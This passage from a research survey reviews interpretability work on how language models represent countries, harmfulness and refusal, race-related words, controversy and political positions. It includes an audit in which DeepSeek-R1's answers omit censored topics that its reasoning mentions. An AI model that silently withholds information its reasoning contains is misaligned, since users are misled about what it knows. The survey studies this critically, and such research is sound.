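Most of these studies use countries as labels because surveys and datasets do, but the labels can be misleading. Veselovsky and colleagues pair Bengali with Bangladesh and French with France, although many Bengali speakers live in India and many French speakers live in Africa. Khanuja and colleagues include England, Scotland and the United Kingdom as three separate entries, so texts about London could belong to two of them.

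Averages also hide differences within a country. If half of a country's people rate the importance of religion at 1 and the other half at 10, the average is 5.5, which nobody chose. Dang and colleagues set their steering strength based on how close it brought the model to such national averages. They also wrote prompts describing a person with the average answers, such as Aarav from India, who is "not very happy" and thinks that homosexuality is "rarely justifiable". A model can match this profile and still misrepresent most Indians.

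Researchers can also study groups smaller than countries. Zou and colleagues include the regions of Assam and Northern Nigeria, and the method of Khanuja and colleagues works with any label that has enough text. A researcher could make separate vectors for rural and urban Mexico, or for two generations in the same city, and compare them with the vectors for whole countries. If the vectors within Mexico differed from each other as much as those for Mexico and Spain, "Mexican culture" would be a poor name for their average.

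## How are politically and socially sensitive concepts represented?

A cluster of "sensitive" concepts could reflect the topic, how much people disagree about it, how harmful the text is, or how likely the model is to decline to answer. These properties often occur together, but they don't have to. In this invented table, 1 means a request has the property and 0 means it doesn't.

| Request | About elections | Contested | Harmful | Model declines |
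|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I register to vote? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Should 16-year-olds have the vote? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Write a message that gives voters the wrong polling day | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| How long should pasta boil? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the pasta question from the request for a false message gives (1, 0, 1, 1). Labeling this vector "harm" would be misleading, because its cosine with harm alone is only 0.58 and the harmless question about registering scores higher on it than the pasta question does. Subtracting the question about registering instead removes the topic and gives (0, 0, 1, 1), which raises the cosine to 0.71 but still mixes harm with declining. Separating those two requires harmful requests that the model answers or harmless ones that it declines.

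### What badly matched requests measure

Many studies of harmfulness contrast a dataset of harmful requests with one of ordinary instructions. *False Sense of Security* tested what classifiers learn from such data by replacing the harmful part of each request and keeping the rest, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Classifiers that had scored at least 98% on the original requests recognised only 8 to 37% of the altered ones as harmless. When GPT-4o also reworded the altered requests from two of the datasets, the classifiers recognised 83 to 100% of them as harmless. The classifiers had therefore learned mostly how people phrase the requests in harmful datasets.

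An exploratory report by Maruyama and Pace, *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, found a similar problem in vectors. They made a vector for each of seven kinds of harm by subtracting the average activation on ordinary instructions. They repeated this for 39 training checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open model. The AUROC was already about 0.9 near the start of training, before the model could have learned what harm is. Rewording the test prompts lowered the AUROC to between 0.6 and 0.8.

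Of the seven vectors, those for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drug abuse formed a fairly tight group. The vector for privacy violations lay furthest from this group, and those for hate speech and discrimination were in between. Part of this arrangement was already visible near the start of training, so vocabulary probably contributes to it. All seven vectors also share contrast texts, which makes them look more alike than the concepts are. Post-training moved the privacy and hate speech vectors somewhat closer to the vector for harm in general.

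A single kind of harm may also be represented by more than one direction. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained a probe for each kind of harm, removed the probe's direction from the activations, and then trained a second probe, which was still highly accurate. The paper suggests that the representation may be nonlinear, but a second linear direction would explain the result just as well.

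### Harmfulness and refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of request, including those missing from the first table: harmful requests that a model refused, harmful ones it answered, harmless ones it refused and harmless ones it answered. At the last token of the user's request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model refused. A researcher who reads only the prompt's last token could therefore mistake a cluster of refusals for a cluster of harmful requests.

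The team then made a vector at each position and tested whether the two have different effects. They asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness vector changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal vector generally left it at "No". The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness vector affects the model's judgement of the request. The second is more ambiguous, because "No" is also a way to refuse. In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one of the researchers said the refusal vector seems mostly to promote the words models use to refuse, and left open whether models represent the idea of declining.

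The harmfulness vectors also varied more across risk categories than the refusal vectors did, so a map of harmfulness could show several groups where a map of refusal shows one.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B are most alike around layer 12 of 32 and diverge in the late layers, so a map from the middle layers is especially likely to merge them. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tracked a harm signal at the last token in four model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the signal was near zero until about layer 8, rose steadily through the middle layers and stayed high in the late ones. Some of that rise could therefore reflect refusal.

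### Safe and harmful statements that differ by one word

Statements avoid the problem of refusal because they don't ask the model to do anything. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) wrote matched pairs of statements, one harmful and one safe. In one dataset of 625 pairs, the two statements differ only by the word "not". In another dataset of 622 pairs, some differ by "not" and others make opposing claims in different words. They followed each statement once with "Yes" and once with "No", and applied contrast-consistent search at every layer of 16 models.

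This gives four probabilities per pair. To check whether they fit together, the team calculated a contradiction index:

CI = p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No)

If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.92 for one statement and 0.11 for the other, and "No" 0.08 and 0.89, the index is 0.17, so the probe clearly accepts the first statement and rejects the second. If it gives "Yes" 0.85 and 0.88, and "No" 0.15 and 0.12, the index is 0.77. A probe that always gives 0.5 has an index of 0.5.

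The method separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy at 28% of layers in models with at least 2 billion parameters, compared with 1.6% of layers in smaller models. At those layers in the larger models, the median contradiction index was still 0.41, not far below that of a probe that always outputs 0.5. Accuracy tended to be higher and contradiction lower in models with instruction tuning or safety training than in base models.

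As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced every "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which keeps the length and position of the word but removes the negation. In the large models, this changed the contradiction index by 0.32 on average, while the difference between the two ways of writing pairs was only 0.07. "Not" appears in 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones, so the probe couldn't have distinguished them by that word alone.

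However, most of the harmful statements are also false, such as the claim that women are too emotional to lead. Since contrast-consistent search is designed to find truth, it could be separating the two sides by truth rather than harm. Adding false but harmless statements, such as one that puts Paris in Spain, and true but harmful ones, such as a stranger's home address, would help distinguish the two explanations.

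### "Black" and "white" as race or colour

Post-training can also change which meaning of a sensitive word a model represents. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used 9,232 prompts to study "black" and "white" in Llama 3 models before and after post-training. The implicit prompts give the model two words, such as "wallet" and "revolver", and ask it to write "black" next to one and "white" next to the other. The explicit prompts ask whether it agrees that black is more related to one and white to the other. The negative words are names of weapons, words for guilt and unpleasant adjectives. The researchers matched the two kinds of prompt in length, word order and phrasing, and varied the order in which the words appeared.

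An unbiased model should pair "black" with the negative word half the time in the implicit task and should never agree with the stereotype in the explicit one. The 70-billion-parameter models gave these results:

| Prompt | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% |
| Implicit, with an instruction to treat the words as colours | not reported | 93.6% |
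| Implicit, with names such as DeShawn and Jake | not reported | 38.5% |

Post-training made direct agreement rare but made the implicit association much stronger. In the third row, the model behaved the same way when the prompt was explicitly about colours, so it may be following the associations of black as a colour, as in "black magic". Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial. That is a reasonable standard for judging output, but the result doesn't show that the model associates Black people with weapons, and the rate with names was below half.

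To find out which meaning the model represents, the team used the 8-billion-parameter versions. They took the activation at "black" or "white" from one of the prompts above and inserted it into a new prompt, which asked whether a placeholder word refers to race or colour. They did this with activations from every layer and averaged the results:

score = ΔP(colour) − ΔP(race)

Each ΔP is how much the insertion changes the probability of that answer, so a positive score indicates colour and a negative score indicates race.

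| Words in the original prompt | Base, implicit | Post-trained, implicit | Post-trained, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | −0.022 | 0.188 | 0.005 |
| The same, as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 | 0.096 |
| Names | −0.038 | −0.345 | −0.334 |

In the post-trained model, the ambiguous words scored almost exactly like colours, and the two sets of scores were strongly correlated across layers (r = 0.94). Names scored strongly as race, so the model can represent race when the context makes it clear.

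Sun and colleagues conclude that the base model represents both meanings about equally. The evidence is weaker here, because the base model's score barely changed even for names. The test may not work well on a model that hasn't learned to answer questions.

A second test, in which each model described its own activations in words, also found a difference. The post-trained model produced 74% fewer descriptions about race on implicit prompts. But it also produced 60% fewer on explicit prompts, so part of the drop could be because post-training made the model less likely to write about race at all.

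### A remedy that adds race instead of removing it

Sun and colleagues propose that representing "black" and "white" as races, rather than only as colours, triggers what the model has learned about avoiding bias. They therefore tried to strengthen the representation of race by replacing the activations at "black" and "white" with those from the phrase "Race: black and white". In the post-trained 8-billion-parameter model, this lowered implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. Replacing the activations in ten consecutive layers worked best in early layers, such as 5 to 14, and had little or no effect after layer 18.

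They also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples that treat the two words as racial terms. The BBQ benchmark in the table consists of questions that invite stereotyped answers.

| Layers fine-tuned | Implicit bias (ideal 50%) | Explicit bias (ideal 0%) | Biased answers on BBQ | Responses without a clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 61.1% | 46.5% | 0.7% |
| 1–20 | 42.3% | 11.5% | 26.4% | 3.7% |
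| 21–32 | 58.7% | 15.1% | 40.7% | 17.4% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the early layers are the better place to intervene. On implicit bias, the two places are about equally good, since 42.3% and 58.7% are almost equally far from 50%. Layers 1 to 20 do better in the other three columns, but that range includes nearly all of the middle third.

Fine-tuning had a larger effect than replacing activations, but it is weaker evidence about the mechanism. Its examples state that Black and white employees face unequal treatment, so the model may have learned to talk about bias rather than to represent race differently. Replacing activations tests the proposed mechanism more directly, but it removed only a little over half of the bias, measured as distance from the ideal of 50%. The study covers only Llama 3 and one pair of words.

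Anyone making a vector for race should use texts whose meaning is clear, because the same ambiguous prompts could give a vector partly about race in a base model but mostly about colour in its post-trained version.

### Can 20 prompts find a direction for controversy?

Controversy is harder to isolate than race because it depends on what people think about a topic. One independent researcher looked for it in GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with no post-training. The researcher used 20 prompts of the form "Socialism is" or "Cloning is", five each on politically controversial, morally controversial, neutral abstract and neutral concrete subjects.

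The activations at the last token were initially too similar for any groups to be visible. Centring removed the effect of the shared sentence form, and some grouping then appeared in the last layer. The main division was between abstract or social subjects and concrete or physical ones, rather than between controversial and neutral ones. The researcher speculated that post-training might create a direction for controversy that base models lack.

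Even this small experiment can show that a shared template hides differences between prompts. It could also have detected a very strong separation between political and neutral abstract subjects. Ten prompts can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so if the real split separated the prompts better than all the others, the p-value would be about 0.008.

But the experiment can't show that GPT-2 has no direction for controversy, because a direction can exist without being the main one. Training a linear classifier on these prompts wouldn't show whether it does either, because activations in this version of GPT-2 have 768 dimensions, enough for the classifier to separate 20 points into almost any two groups. The classifier would also have to work on new subjects. The subjects in the experiment differed in their number of tokens. The experiment also included no post-trained model, so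 it couldn't test the speculation about post-training.

### Left and right on four axes

A single left–right vector has a similar problem to a single vector for harm. Suppose two numbers represent a political position, the first for support for economic equality and the second for support for civil liberty. If left-wing texts are at (1, 1) and right-wing texts are at (−1, −1), subtracting the second from the first gives the vector (2, 2). A party that wants economic equality and strong authority is at (1, −1) and scores 0 on this vector, the same as a party with no position on either. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues note that people commonly describe France's National Front as far right, though some of its economic policies lean left.

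They therefore used four axes: equality versus markets, international versus national interests, liberty versus authority, and progress versus tradition. They collected about 10,000 statements on 17 topics, with left-leaning and right-leaning versions for each topic, and used them to make vectors in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In Llama3-8B, statements from the two sides of the economic axis almost overlapped in early layers and separated clearly after the middle ones.

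The separation between axes also depended on depth. At layer 8 of Llama3-8B, the vectors for economic equality and civil authority had a correlation of 0.85, although the framework classes the first concept as left and the second as right. At layer 28 the correlation was −0.17. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model confuses the two concepts in early layers and that their method separates them in later ones.

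The figure of 0.85 calls for some caution because these vectors were first principal components, which have no natural sign. The researcher has to decide which end is left, and that is difficult at layer 8, where the two sides may hardly differ. Reversing one vector would turn 0.85 into −0.85. The method was also unreliable overall. In four of the eight models, even its best vectors distinguished left from right with an average accuracy of only 50 to 54%. Across all eight models, difference in means reached 64 to 92% and linear probes reached 92 to 96%.

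Stronger evidence for using several axes comes from statements in two political questionnaires that were not in the training data. Probes for the separate axes remained accurate on these statements, while a probe trained only on left and right was less accurate.

Political vectors can also show the difference between a stance and a tendency to avoid stating one. When the researchers steered Mistral-7B to the right and asked about taxing the rich, the most likely next words in later layers were negative about the tax. In the last two layers, the top word changed to "subject", which could begin an answer that the question is subjective. This shows that a neutral answer can follow from activations that favour one side, but it doesn't reveal an opinion the model already had, because the researchers added the stance themselves.

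Researchers also need to test a political label against related concepts. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a feature labelled as alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. To check that it wasn't a general propaganda feature, the researchers amplified it on controversial topics from other countries, and the model still began to write about the Communist Party. They tested a feature for American exceptionalism in the same way. Both passed, though a feature that only promoted the words "Communist Party" would also have passed the first test.

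### Missing answers and missing knowledge

A model's answer may leave out a political event because the model has no information about it, or because training or an external filter keeps that information out. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, studied such omissions in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They took 646 topics from an archive of articles censored by Chinese authorities and, in February and March 2025, prompted the model in Mandarin to comment on each one.

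Requests on 12 topics returned neither reasoning nor an answer; four gave an error and eight came back blank. For another 72 topics, about 11% of the total, the reasoning contained words from the topic but the answer contained none of them. This happened more often with specific events than with broad issues, and the legal system, politics and history were among the subjects most affected. Neither problem occurred with any of the 20 comparison topics, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

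A missing answer therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. The word count doesn't prove that the model has it either, because the model could be repeating the topic's words from the prompt in its reasoning. A detailed discussion of the event in the reasoning would be better evidence.

Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and compared V3's answers with R1's. Words such as "government" and "transparency" were often missing from R1's answers, but so were "core" and "dimension", which suggests that some of the difference is just style.

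The audit studied the model's text output, not its activations. It used DeepSeek's online service, so a filter outside the model could have caused the errors and blanks. Because the model's weights are public, researchers could run it themselves and test whether its middle layers distinguish true from false statements about an event missing from its answers.

### Who chooses the opposite?

Hu and colleagues set equality against markets. A supporter of markets might object that the opposite of a market is state control, and a supporter of equality might say that the opposite of equality is privilege. None of these choices is neutral. One solution is to have people from each side write prompts for both poles, make a vector from each side's prompts, and report the cosine similarity between the two vectors. A low similarity would show that the two sides don't mean the same thing by the concept.

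Neutral texts help to separate a stance from the act of taking one. The prompts in *Clash of Languages* (2026) ask for texts that support, oppose or simply discuss each of 14 political topics. From activations on such texts, a researcher could calculate

stance = pro − con

advocacy = ½(pro + con) − neutral

Suppose two numbers describe each text, the first for which side it supports and the second for how strongly it argues. With pro at (1, 1), con at (−1, 1) and neutral at (0, 0), the formulas give (2, 0) for stance and (0, 1) for advocacy. Repeating this with a topic that nobody disputes, such as repairing a bridge, would show whether the advocacy vector is specific to controversy. The wording has to be equally strong on both sides. The prompts include "promoting" for one side and "questioning" for the other, and contrasting only those two would mix stance with strength.

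Labels taken from someone else's decisions can still mix different concepts. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) uses 122,000 posts that X (formerly Twitter) removed in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia. Some broke the platform's rules, and governments had requested the removal of others. A vector that contrasts removed posts with the rest could therefore group threats with criticism of a government.

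Contrastive pairs can also repeat the stereotypes they are meant to study. Sadiekh and colleagues pair the claim that women are too emotional to lead with the statement that women are effective leaders in many fields. These statements differ in emotion and competence as well as harm, so the resulting vector could lie close to an emotion vector because of the pair's wording. Adding "not" to an insult has a different drawback, since both texts still link the group with the insult. A fairer set would make the same claims about many groups, including groups without that stereotype, so that researchers could check whether the vector changes with the group.

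People from the groups concerned should review the texts before anyone makes a vector from them, and researchers should keep each reviewer's label rather than only an average. Suppose ten people review a joke about a minority and eight call it harmless, but the two who object are the only members of that minority on the panel. A majority vote would put the joke in the safe set, so the vector for harm would partly point away from what those two recognised as harmful. With the separate labels, a researcher could make one vector from the majority's judgements and another from the minority's, and see how far apart they are.
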